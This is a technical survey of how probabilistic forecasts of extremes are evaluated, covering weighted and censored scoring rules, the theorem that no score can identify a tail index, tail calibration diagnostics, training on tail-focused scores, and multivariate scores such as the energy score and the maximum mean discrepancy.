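*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vase holding one silver ball, two orange and three blue, where a player wins only by drawing silver. Jim believes the counts are one, four and one, and Pam believes they are two, one and three. Under the plain logarithmic score, Pam does better by 0.20 nats on average because she is right about the common blue balls, but only Jim has the correct chance of winning. The censored score merges orange and blue into "not silver".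 Jim's forecast then matches the true probabilities, and Pam's scores 0.07 nats worse on average.

### When a weighted score is strictly locally proper

Redhead and co-authors (2026) say that weighted scores generally lose strict local propriety, citing de Punder and colleagues. Weather researchers, including Van Velthoven and colleagues, use the threshold-weighted CRPS as a proper score. These positions are compatible because propriety and strict local propriety are different properties.

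A forecast is right on a region if it gives the correct probability to every event inside that region. A weighted score is strictly locally proper if it meets three conditions:

- it depends only on what the forecast says about the region (de Punder and colleagues call such a score localizing);
- no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution;
- only forecasts that are right on the region match the true distribution's expected score.

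The theorem of de Punder and colleagues gives a way to build such scores from any strictly proper score. The analyst censors the forecast by moving all the probability it places outside the region to a single point, the pivot. Any outcome outside the region is also replaced with the pivot, and the original score is then applied. The expected excess of F over the truth G is the original score's expected excess for the censored F over the censored G. It is zero only if the censored versions are identical, which happens exactly when F and G agree on the region. The pivot must not be a value inside the region that already carries probability, or the analyst could not tell the moved probability from the probability already there.

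This construction turns the logarithmic score into the censored likelihood score. For the CRPS with a one-sided tail, the pivot is the threshold, so censoring is the same as the clipping described above and gives the threshold-weighted CRPS.

The gap formula confirms this, because the expected excess for the region above r is the integral of (F − G)² from r upwards. This integral depends only on the probabilities of exceeding r and each higher level, and it is zero only if F and G agree on all of them. Holzmann and Klar (2017) had already proved this one-sided case in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*. The result holds for any finite threshold, though no expected score can identify how a tail behaves in the limit. A similar argument covers two tails at once, because the probabilities of falling below a low threshold and above a high one do not depend on how the forecast distributes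 probability between the two thresholds.

A middle interval is different because the threshold-weighted CRPS can rank a model with the wrong density inside it ahead of one with the right density. Suppose the operator cares only about loads between 48 and 52 GW, and the true distribution puts 31% of the probability below the interval, 38% inside it and 31% above. Model C matches the true density inside the interval but puts 21% below and 41% above. Its distribution function is therefore 0.1 too low at every threshold in the interval, and its expected excess is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 GW. Model B's mean is 0.1 GW too high, which makes its density slightly wrong inside the interval, but its expected excess is only 0.0004 GW. The threshold-weighted CRPS therefore ranks B ahead of C.

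The score is still proper here, since neither model scores better than the true distribution. But it also depends on how the forecast divides the probability outside the interval between the two sides, so it is not strictly locally proper. De Punder and colleagues propose a censored CRPS, which moves the outside probability to the two ends of the interval in proportions that don't depend on the forecast. Under that score, C has no excess. They accept that a score that uses the extra information can have merits. An operator would usually want to know whether a forecast errs high or low.

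Lerch and colleagues also use weights that rise smoothly around the threshold, instead of cutting off sharply, and never reach zero. Because these weights are positive on the whole line, the threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly proper in the ordinary sense.

### A tail region taken from the forecast itself

The guarantee no longer holds if the forecast determines which thresholds count. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural forecaster built on Lévy stable distributions, a family that allows very heavy and lopsided tails. The paper reports a "Tail-CRPS", which integrates the squared error below the forecast's own 10% quantile and above its 90% quantile. A forecaster can shrink the scored region by moving the two quantiles outwards.

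The table illustrates the effect using the operator's load. It lists expected scores in GW for the true distribution, a forecast with twice the correct standard deviation, and an absurd forecast that assigns a 50% probability each to loads of exactly 0 and exactly 100 GW.

| Forecast | Tail-CRPS, limits from the forecast | twCRPS, limits fixed at 44.9 and 55.1 GW | qwCRPS, levels below 10% and above 90% |
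|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Either 0 or 100 GW | 0 | 22.4 | 1.0 |

Doubling the spread cuts the Tail-CRPS by about 85%. The absurd forecast has a 10% quantile of 0 GW and a 90% quantile of 100 GW, so it gets a perfect score whenever the load falls between them. Both proper scores rank the true distribution first.

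Holzmann and Klar point out that the quantile-weighted CRPS is also computed over a region that depends on the forecast. It remains proper because it measures how far each quantile lies from the outcome, so moving a quantile outwards incurs a penalty. In the Tail-CRPS, moving a quantile outwards only removes thresholds from the integral. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in survival analysis, where scores with forecast-dependent weights sometimes ranked the true distribution below a wrong one. They recommend fixing the censoring independently of the forecast.

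Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the Tail-CRPS is not strictly proper and that a model can lower it by widening its forecasts. They keep it because they apply it to every model in the same way, but the comparison is still biased if the score favours wide forecasts. DeepLévy has the best Tail-CRPS, at 0.461 against 0.479 for the closest conventional model, but its CRPS is worse, at 0.293 against 0.266.

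Its lead probably doesn't come from excessive width. 88.9% of outcomes fell below its 90% quantile and 97.6% below its 99.5% quantile, so its upper tail was still too thin, though less so than its rivals'. Other features of the study weaken the result more:

- **Selected test periods.** For the Bitcoin and COVID-19 data, the test scores cover only periods chosen for their heavy tails. This is a form of selection by outcome, and it favours heavy-tailed forecasts.
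- **Few simulated paths.** Each forecast consists of 100 paths, so the 99.5% quantile depends on the most extreme one or two.
- **Inconsistent scores.** Every model's reported Tail-CRPS is larger than its CRPS. An integral over part of the range cannot exceed the integral over all of it, so the published values must involve some further scaling or a different calculation.

### Whether weighting helps to find the better model

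A proper weighted score ranks the true distribution first in expectation, but an analyst has only a finite sample. Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting makes it easier to detect the better forecast. They use the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would explain. When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, compares the likelihoods of the full data. A test on the unweighted logarithmic score is very close to this, and in their simulations it generally did at least as well as tests on the weighted scores.

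They also designed a setting to favour weighting, with samples of 100 and forecasts that differed only above zero. Weighting helped when the true distribution had a light tail. When it had a heavy tail, tests with a high threshold increasingly came out in favour of the forecast whose tail was too light. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS reduces to the integral of (1 − F)² above it, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. This integral is smallest for the forecast that puts the least probability above the threshold.

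In 100 independent days, there is a 37% chance that the load never exceeds 59.3 GW. In every such sample, Model A's threshold-weighted CRPS above 59.3 GW is exactly zero, which is better than the true distribution's score. An analyst therefore needs a threshold low enough that the load exceeds it a reasonable number of times in the sample.

Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations leave out the main reason for weighting. In one design the forecasts were all correct below zero, and in the other they were about equally wrong inside and outside the region, so ignoring the rest of the distribution could not help. Weighting is useful when a forecast is good in the tail and poor elsewhere, and the user doesn't care about the errors elsewhere. They prove that the best test of which forecast is right on the region, regardless of the rest of the distribution, uses the censored likelihood score.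 De Punder and colleagues extend the proof to time series and show that the conditional likelihood score does not give an optimal test.

The disagreement is about what the user wants to know. Someone looking for the true distribution should use all the data, but someone choosing between two flawed models for a decision that depends on the tail should use a censored score, and will need enough extreme observations to tell the models apart.

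### Training on a weighted score

A developer can also train a model on a weighted score to make it fit the tail better. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) proposes the threshold-weighted CRPS for this purpose. The paper's models correct the bias and spread of wind forecasts from weather ensembles.

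Improving forecasts of extremes can make forecasts of ordinary values worse. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, trained linear models and convolutional neural networks to forecast wind in the Netherlands 48 hours ahead. For the linear models, they found a strong trade-off between accuracy on extreme and ordinary winds, even after they tuned the weight. The choice of distribution, such as truncated normal or log-normal, made no significant difference.

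To see where the trade-off comes from, suppose the load follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, centred on 50 GW with a scale of 3 GW. The operator's model can issue only normal distributions centred on 50 GW, so training only sets the standard deviation. One developer sets it by minimizing the plain CRPS, and another by minimizing the pinball loss at the 99% level, which puts all the weight on that quantile.

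| Training score | Standard deviation chosen | Outcomes above the 99% quantile | Outcomes inside the 80% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 3.55 GW | 3.2% | 78% | 2.26 GW |
| Pinball loss at 99% | 5.04 GW | 1.0% | 88% | 2.32 GW |

The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 2.25 GW. Training on the 99% quantile corrects that quantile but raises the excess CRPS from 0.01 to 0.07 GW and makes the intervals for ordinary days too wide. A model with one adjustable number cannot fit both the body and the tail of a distribution whose shape differs from its own. If the model could issue Laplace distributions, both developers would arrive at the true one and there would be no trade-off. A developer who sees a large trade-off should therefore suspect that the model is too rigid, and try a more flexible one before deciding how much accuracy in the body to give up.

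## The case that no expected score can identify a tail

A weighted score measures forecast performance above a chosen threshold, but risk analysts often want to know how the tail behaves beyond every threshold they can observe. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no expected score, weighted or not, can determine this tail behavior. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) instead propose checking the calibration of extremes directly.

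### The generalized Pareto approximation

Extreme value theory describes a tail by what happens after an outcome passes a high threshold t. For most standard distributions, the size of the excess is approximately generalized Pareto:

P(Y > t + x | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess and may change with the threshold. The shape ξ, called the extreme value index, sets how fast the tail decays. If ξ is positive, the tail decays like a power of x and very large outcomes remain possible. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), as it does for normal and exponential distributions. If ξ is negative, outcomes have a finite upper limit.

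Small errors in the index matter when an analyst extrapolates. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, compare two generalized Pareto distributions with a median of 1, one with an index of 1 and the other with an index of 1.1. The level that outcomes exceed 1% of the time is 99 for the first and 138 for the second.

### Why no score can elicit the index

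Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score has its best expected value only when the forecaster reports the true value of that feature. Squared error does this for the mean, and the pinball loss does it for a quantile.

When two distributions are mixed, the mixture's extreme value index is the larger of their two indices, whereas its mean is a weighted average of their means. For example, if 99.9% of outcomes come from a distribution with index 0 and 0.1% from one with index 1/4, the mixture has index 1/4, because the heavier tail eventually dominates however rare it is. Brehmer and Strokorb call any feature that follows this rule a max-functional. The highest possible outcome is another example.

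Suppose a score elicited the tail index. When all outcomes come from the light-tailed distribution, reporting 0 must then have a better expected score than reporting 1/4. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly as the share of heavy-tailed outcomes rises from zero, so reporting 0 still has the better expected score when that share is small enough. But the true index is 1/4 for any positive share, which contradicts the assumption that the score elicits the index.

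Some features that fail this test can still be computed from elicitable ones. No score elicits the variance alone, but a forecaster can report the mean and the mean square, both elicitable, from which the analyst can compute the variance. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this does not work for max-functionals. Under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved elicitable features determines the index.

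### Why proper scores cannot separate tails

A forecaster could instead report the whole distribution, leaving the analyst to grade it with a proper score and read off the index. The second part of the theorem rules this out too. Let G be the true distribution, H a distribution with a heavier tail, and F the forecast that mixes them, with a share λ of H. As before, S(F, G) is the expected penalty for issuing F when outcomes follow G. For any proper score,

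S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

Since F is a mixture, S(F, F) equals λS(F, H) + (1 − λ)S(F, G). Propriety gives S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F) and S(F, H) ≥ S(H, H). Substituting both and rearranging gives the inequality. The bracket does not depend on λ, so if it is finite, the forecaster can make the penalty as small as they like by shrinking λ, while the forecast keeps the index of H.

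Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and the forecast replaces 0.1% of it with a generalized Pareto distribution of scale 1 and index 1/4. The integral of (H − G)² is 0.0129, so by the gap formula the expected CRPS rises by 0.001² × 0.0129, or about 0.000000013, compared with an expected score of 0.5 for the true distribution. The logarithmic score does not help much, since the inequality limits its increase to less than 0.0001 nats.

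| Level | True chance of exceeding it | Forecast chance | Forecast ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 148 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 440,000 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 375 |

Weighted scores are proper, so the theorem covers them. Taillardat and colleagues had already proved the result for the weighted CRPS by keeping the true distribution up to a high threshold and attaching a different tail beyond it. In the example, a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only levels above 20 makes the error larger in relative terms, at 0.1% of the true distribution's own score. But on average, only one outcome in 485 million exceeds 20.

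### What the theorem leaves open

Despite the theorem, a strictly proper score still ranks the true distribution ahead of a forecast with the wrong tail, though possibly by a margin too small to measure. The Brier score also remains proper for a fixed threshold, as does the pinball loss for a fixed quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need only a high quantile, or the average loss beyond it, and that the index is mainly a tool for extrapolating to these quantities.

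*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) objects that the argument applies equally to the variance, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary outcomes. Moving one millionth of the same exponential distribution's probability to the value 1,000 roughly doubles the variance but raises the expected CRPS by about 0.000000001. On this view, the real obstacle is that no method can be used to evaluate a part of the distribution that the data do not reach, unless the analyst assumes some link between the observed values and the tail, such as the one extreme value theory supplies.

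This objection seems right about what the theorem means in practice. The forecast in the example is hard to reject because outcomes near 20 almost never happen, and a different score would not make them happen more often.

Using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues consider a collection of proper scores in which at least one always detects a heavier tail by some minimum margin. They prove that whenever the truth has a heavier tail than a forecast G, the collection must contain scores that give G arbitrarily large penalties. Such a collection could distinguish a correct forecast from an incorrect one but could not usefully rank two imperfect forecasts. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) instead rescales the largest observations and uses scoring rules to compare them with the forecast's tail above a high threshold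 or with its Pareto limit.

### How tail calibration works

Allen and colleagues split the chance of an extreme outcome into two factors:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x | Y > t).

The first factor concerns how often outcomes pass the threshold (occurrence), and the second how far they go beyond it (severity). The analyst checks both using n forecasts F₁, ..., Fₙ and their outcomes y₁, ..., yₙ.

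1. **Occurrence ratio.** Divide the number of outcomes above t by the number forecast, which is the sum of 1 − Fᵢ(t) over all cases. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave extremes too little probability.
2. **Excess PIT.** For each outcome above t, compute zᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)). This is the ordinary PIT applied to the part of the forecast above the threshold. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 indicate a forecast tail that is too light, and too many near 0 a tail that is too heavy.
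3. **Combined ratio.** For each u between 0 and 1, count the outcomes above t with an excess PIT of at most u, and divide by the number of exceedances forecast. At u = 1 this equals the occurrence ratio.
4. **Diagnostic plot.** Draw the combined ratio against u for several thresholds. Tail-calibrated forecasts give curves close to the diagonal.

Suppose the grid operator forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW for each of 1,000 days, and sets the threshold at 55.1 GW. The model forecasts 100 exceedances, but 130 occur, so the occurrence ratio is 1.3. A load of 58 GW has an excess PIT of 0.77, meaning that 77% of exceedances should have been smaller. An excess PIT of 0.5 corresponds to 56.6 GW. If 50 of the 130 loads fall between 55.1 and 56.6 GW, the combined ratio at 0.5 is 50/100, which is on the diagonal. The curve then climbs to 1.3 at the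 right-hand edge, which shows that the forecast gives too little probability to loads above 56.6 GW.

In the formal definition, the combined ratio must approach u for every u as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Comparing the distributions of the excess directly in this limit could not distinguish two very different heavy tails, because the chance that an outcome above the threshold exceeds it by any fixed amount tends to 1 whatever the tail index.

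Both checks are necessary when forecasts vary from case to case. A forecaster who triples the probability of exceeding each extreme level gets the severity right but the occurrence wrong. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster, who issues suitable distributions on the wrong days. This forecaster predicts the right number of exceedances overall, but expects small excesses on days when large ones occur. If the forecast is the same every time, checking the occurrence ratio at all high thresholds is enough.

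Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. The unfocused forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues has a flat PIT histogram, but its occurrence ratio above the 99% quantile of outcomes is about 0.54, meaning that it forecasts almost twice as many exceedances as are observed.

### Ideal, climatological and extremist forecasters

Allen and colleagues illustrate the diagnostics with a benchmark that Taillardat and colleagues designed. Each case has a rate Δ drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4, and an outcome drawn from an exponential distribution with that rate. Over all cases, the outcomes follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and index 1/4.

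The ideal forecaster knows Δ and issues the correct exponential distribution. The climatological forecaster does not know Δ and always issues the generalized Pareto distribution. The extremist knows Δ but divides it by 1.4, which makes every forecast quantile 40% too large. The CRPS column below comes from Taillardat and colleagues' simulation of a million cases, and the other figures follow from the distributions' formulas.

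| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, relative to ideal | Occurrence ratio above the 99% quantile | Excess PIT values below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Climatological | 114% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Extremist | 107% | 0.42 | 62% |

The extremist beats the climatological forecaster on the CRPS because it distinguishes the dangerous days from the others, but it fails the tail check because it exaggerates the danger. The climatological forecaster passes the check because it gets the overall frequency right, even though it cannot tell the days apart.

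The benchmark also shows why the index alone is a poor standard. The extremist overstates the chance of exceeding a level by a factor that grows without limit as the level rises, yet Taillardat and colleagues argue that an evaluation should favour it over the climatological forecaster because its tail is exponential, like the ideal forecaster's. The right index also depends on what the forecaster knows, since the ideal forecaster always issues an index of 0 for outcomes whose overall index is 1/4. If the scale of the forecast tail does not vary at random from case to case and the occurrence ratio tends to 1, the forecast is tail calibrated exactly when its generalized Pareto index and scale match those of the outcomes.

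### The European precipitation study

Allen and colleagues applied the diagnostics to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecasts. They compared four methods:

- the raw 51-member ensemble from ECMWF;
- a smoothed version, which fits a logistic distribution to each ensemble's mean and standard deviation;
- a statistical correction of the ensemble's bias and spread that issues logistic distributions;
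- the same correction with generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions, which allow heavier tails.

All three fitted distributions assign any probability below zero to zero rainfall. The researchers estimated both corrections by minimizing the CRPS over 20 years of past forecasts. They then checked tail calibration at 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles of earlier observations.

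The raw ensemble was too narrow and predicted too much rain on average, and its tail calibration got worse as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to harm overall calibration. The logistic correction produced forecasts that looked calibrated overall, but its tail was much too light. Only the GEV correction did well on both overall and tail calibration. The logistic correction still had a CRPS about 1% better, so an analyst who relied on average CRPS would have chosen the method whose tail was too light.

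The formal tests support this contrast, although the results for the GEV forecasts were mixed. At 10 and 15 mm, the other three methods had p-values of zero, to numerical precision, for both occurrence and severity.

| GEV forecasts | 5 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value for occurrence | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| p-value for severity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The high p-value for severity at 15 mm may reflect a better fit or just the smaller number of cases, perhaps 400 compared with 2,400 at 5 mm. The tests also treat all forecasts as independent, although one storm can affect many stations on the same day. When the researchers gave each station its own threshold, forecasts of occurrence became more reliable. But the excess PIT values were uneven for all three methods they showed, and the corrected tail was still too light.

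### Objections to tail calibration

As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster can be tail calibrated while ignoring everything known about the current situation. When Δ is 0.25, the true chance of exceeding the overall 99% quantile is 11.5%, and when Δ is 1 it is 0.02%. The climatological forecaster gives 1% in both cases. Random errors can also cancel. A forecaster who multiplies the correct probabilities of exceeding all extreme levels by either 1.5 or 0.5, depending on a coin toss, is tail calibrated on average.

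Allen and colleagues reply that analysts can group the cases by the available information and repeat the check within each group. When the cases are split into three groups by Δ, the ideal forecaster stays on the diagonal and the climatological forecaster departs from it. They suggest preferring the forecaster who remains tail calibrated with respect to the most information. This extends the principle of seeking the sharpest calibrated forecast, but it cannot rank two forecasters who both fail the check or who each have information the other lacks. Tail calibration is therefore a poor substitute for a score when the task is to choose among flawed models.

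Analysts also have to choose a threshold, and raising it to exclude more of the body of the distribution leaves less data. Allen and colleagues accept this tradeoff and show results at several thresholds, which may vary by place or season.

The shortage of data is harder to overcome. If the 99% quantile is correct, the operator's occurrence ratio above it over 1,000 days will fall between 0.4 and 1.6 about 96% of the time. To distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from 1 at two standard errors, the operator needs about 100 exceedances, or 27 years of daily forecasts. At the 99.9% quantile, the same precision takes more than 270 years.

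The practical problem behind the theorem also affects tail calibration. The exponential forecast with 0.1% of a heavier tail fails the formal definition because its occurrence ratio tends to zero. But at level 15 the forecast implies one exceedance in 440,000 cases, so an analyst would need well over a million cases to notice that the exceedances were missing. The diagnostics do describe errors more clearly when there are enough data to detect them. The operator can read the direction and size of an error from an occurrence ratio of 1.3, but not from a difference in average scores. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses the occurrence ratio and excess PIT values for this purpose.

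### The distribution of CRPS values

Taillardat and colleagues keep the CRPS but look at the whole distribution of its values instead of the mean. When the outcome y is very large, the CRPS is approximately y minus a term that depends on the forecast but not on y. For the climatological forecaster this term never changes, so large CRPS values have the same generalized Pareto tail as the outcomes. For a better-informed forecaster, the term varies with the situation.

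In the benchmark, an outcome of 10 gives the climatological forecaster a CRPS of 8.0 every time. The ideal forecaster scores 4.7 if Δ was 0.25 and a large outcome was likely, but 8.5 if Δ was 1 and a large outcome was unlikely. Useful information about extremes therefore makes the distribution of large CRPS values differ from the climatological one.

The proposed index measures that separation. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the outcomes above a threshold and computes Ω, a squared distance between this distribution and the CRPS values from the same cases. The index is

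T = 1 − Ω(climatological) / Ω(forecast).

The index is 0 for the climatological forecaster and approaches 1 as the separation grows. In a million simulated cases, it ranked the calibrated forecasters by how much they knew, and the order held as the threshold rose. It can therefore detect a lack of information that an overall tail calibration check misses.

However, the extremists had an even higher index than the ideal forecaster. Taillardat and colleagues therefore restrict the index to forecasts that have passed a calibration check, and they leave its formal theory to later work. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* calls the approach useful but says it is unclear how to turn the approach into a general rule for ranking models.

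### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, add tail miscalibration to the training objective:

average CRPS + γ × TMCB.

Tail miscalibration (TMCB) multiplies the sorted excess PIT values by the occurrence ratio and averages their distances from evenly spaced values. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. With enough data, the true distribution has a TMCB of zero, so the penalty does no harm if the model can represent the truth. Penalizing only uneven excess PIT values made the forecasts much worse on other measures, because the model could then get the frequency of extremes wrong without increasing the penalty.

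The researchers forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK stations and set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5% quantile. They tested a linear model and a neural network that both issue truncated normal distributions, and a generative network that produces samples without assuming a distribution. They trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 truncated normal networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated in the tail, so extra flexibility alone did not fix the problem.

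The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, with γ set to 5. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse. The second penalty is the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS).

| Model | Added penalty | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | TMCB | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | twCRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Truncated normal network | TMCB | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
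| Truncated normal network | twCRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | TMCB | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The 187% deterioration is large in relative terms because the linear model started with good overall calibration. Its tail was poor, and in absolute terms the model gained more there than it lost elsewhere. The truncated normal network's average gain was small, but the effect varied between networks. The penalty helped those with the worst tails and slightly harmed some that were already good.

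Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three models and barely reduced average accuracy. A proper score can therefore correct much of a tail's miscalibration at a moderate threshold, even though it cannot identify the limiting tail. Wessel and colleagues did not have enough data to test much higher thresholds. Developers may also be able to correct the tail after training. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) takes up this approach.

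## The case for comparing whole paths: maximum mean discrepancy and signatures

The scores and checks described so far evaluate one quantity at a single point in time. Many disasters are joint events, such as several consecutive hours of very high load or shortages in neighbouring regions on the same evening. Scores for whole paths can measure whether a forecast represents the dependence between hours and between regions correctly. But they are not automatically sensitive to the tail, and the most elaborate ones are hard to compute.

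### Joint events and step-by-step scores

Suppose the grid operator's reserves can cover two hours above 55.1 GW but not three in a row, and each hour has a 10% chance of exceeding that level. If the hours are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1%. If high load always lasts for all three hours, the chance is 10%. A forecast that assumes independence and one that assumes perfect dependence get the same average CRPS, because the score uses only the separate distribution of each hour. Checking tail calibration hour by hour cannot distinguish them either.

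### Four scores for several quantities at once

The energy score extends the CRPS by measuring distances between vectors instead of numbers:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y lists the outcomes for all hours or regions, X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. The score is strictly proper, but its penalty for a wrong correlation is small. *Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess) calls the energy score notoriously insensitive to correlation, and *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) warns that it gets worse at telling forecasts apart as the number of dimensions grows.

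The variogram score compares differences between pairs of quantities:

VS(F, y) = Σ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs and the analyst chooses the power p. It responds strongly to correlation but is not strictly proper. Adding 10 GW to the forecast for every hour leaves all the differences, and so the score, unchanged. The score also uses only the size of each difference, so a forecast that the load will rise by 5 GW between two hours scores the same as a forecast that it will fall by 5 GW.

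Roordink and Hess propose a conditional CRPS. For two hours, it adds the CRPS of the first hour's forecast to the CRPS of the second hour's forecast given the first hour's outcome. This requires conditional distributions, which an ensemble does not provide directly.

The CRPS-Sum, which several machine-learning papers have used to rank models, adds up all the series and computes the CRPS of the total. It is proper but not strictly proper.

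To compare these scores, suppose the loads in two consecutive hours each have a standard deviation of 4 GW, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The chance that both exceed 55.1 GW is 6.9%. A forecast with the right distribution for each hour but no correlation between them gives a probability of 1%. The table gives the expected scores.

| Score | True distribution | Forecast without correlation | Increase |
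|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 2.26 GW | 2.26 GW | 0% |
| CRPS-Sum | 4.40 GW | 4.49 GW | 2% |
| Energy score | 3.31 GW | 3.45 GW | 4% |
| Conditional CRPS | 3.24 GW | 4.51 GW | 39% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 1.2 GW² | 10.7 GW² | 820% |

A missing correlation can add only these small percentages to a strictly proper score, even when the forecast understates a joint extreme by a factor of seven. The number of days of data an analyst needs to detect the error also depends on how much each score varies from day to day.

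### Random noise and the CRPS-Sum

Koochali and colleagues tested the CRPS-Sum on daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. They compared GP-Copula, a neural forecaster that models dependence between series, with two trivial models. The first forecasts every currency as the average of all eight currencies' latest values, plus a little random noise. The second forecasts each currency as its own latest value plus noise.

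| Model | CRPS | CRPS-Sum | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0092 | 0.0070 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for every currency | 0.4425 | 0.0049 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's latest value | 0.0077 | 0.0048 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial model is useless for forecasting any single currency, with a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula, but its CRPS-Sum is better. Its errors cancel in the sum because eight copies of the average add up to the same total as the eight latest values.

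The second trivial model beats GP-Copula on all three scores, so its result does not reveal a flaw in the CRPS-Sum. Exchange rates are hard to predict from their own past, which makes the latest value a strong forecast. The paper's title describes both models as random noise, but only the first shows that the CRPS-Sum can be misleading.

Koochali and colleagues also found that the CRPS-Sum responds unevenly to errors in correlation. Suppose two series have equal variances and the forecast treats them as independent. The expected CRPS-Sum is 23% above its best value if their true correlation is −0.8, but only 2% above if it is +0.8. The score is therefore less sensitive to the error when the series rise together, which matters most for simultaneous shortages.

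### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions through the similarity of their samples. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how alike two objects are. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical objects and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. If X and X′ are draws from P, and Y and Y′ are draws from Q, then

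MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The first two terms measure how similar draws from the same distribution are, and the third measures how similar draws from different distributions are. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. For characteristic kernels, a large class that includes the RBF kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025), in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, give an equivalent definition that explains the name, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over a set of functions that the kernel defines.

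With N samples x₁, ..., x_N from P and M samples y₁, ..., y_M from Q, an unbiased estimate is

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (N(N − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (M(M − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (NM),

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a sample with itself. Including those comparisons, and dividing by N² and M² instead, gives a biased estimate that is never negative.

A forecaster usually issues a new distribution for each day and observes only one outcome from it. The kernel score handles this case:

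S(F, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y).

The second term rewards members that resemble the outcome, and the first penalizes members that resemble each other. When outcomes follow G, issuing F instead of G raises the expected score by MMD²(F, G), so the score is proper for any kernel and strictly proper for a characteristic one.

### How the CRPS is related to the MMD

The CRPS is itself a kernel score, apart from a factor of two. By its third form, issuing F when outcomes follow G raises the expected CRPS by

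E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ come from F, and Y and Y′ from G. This is the gap formula in another form, and it is half the energy distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

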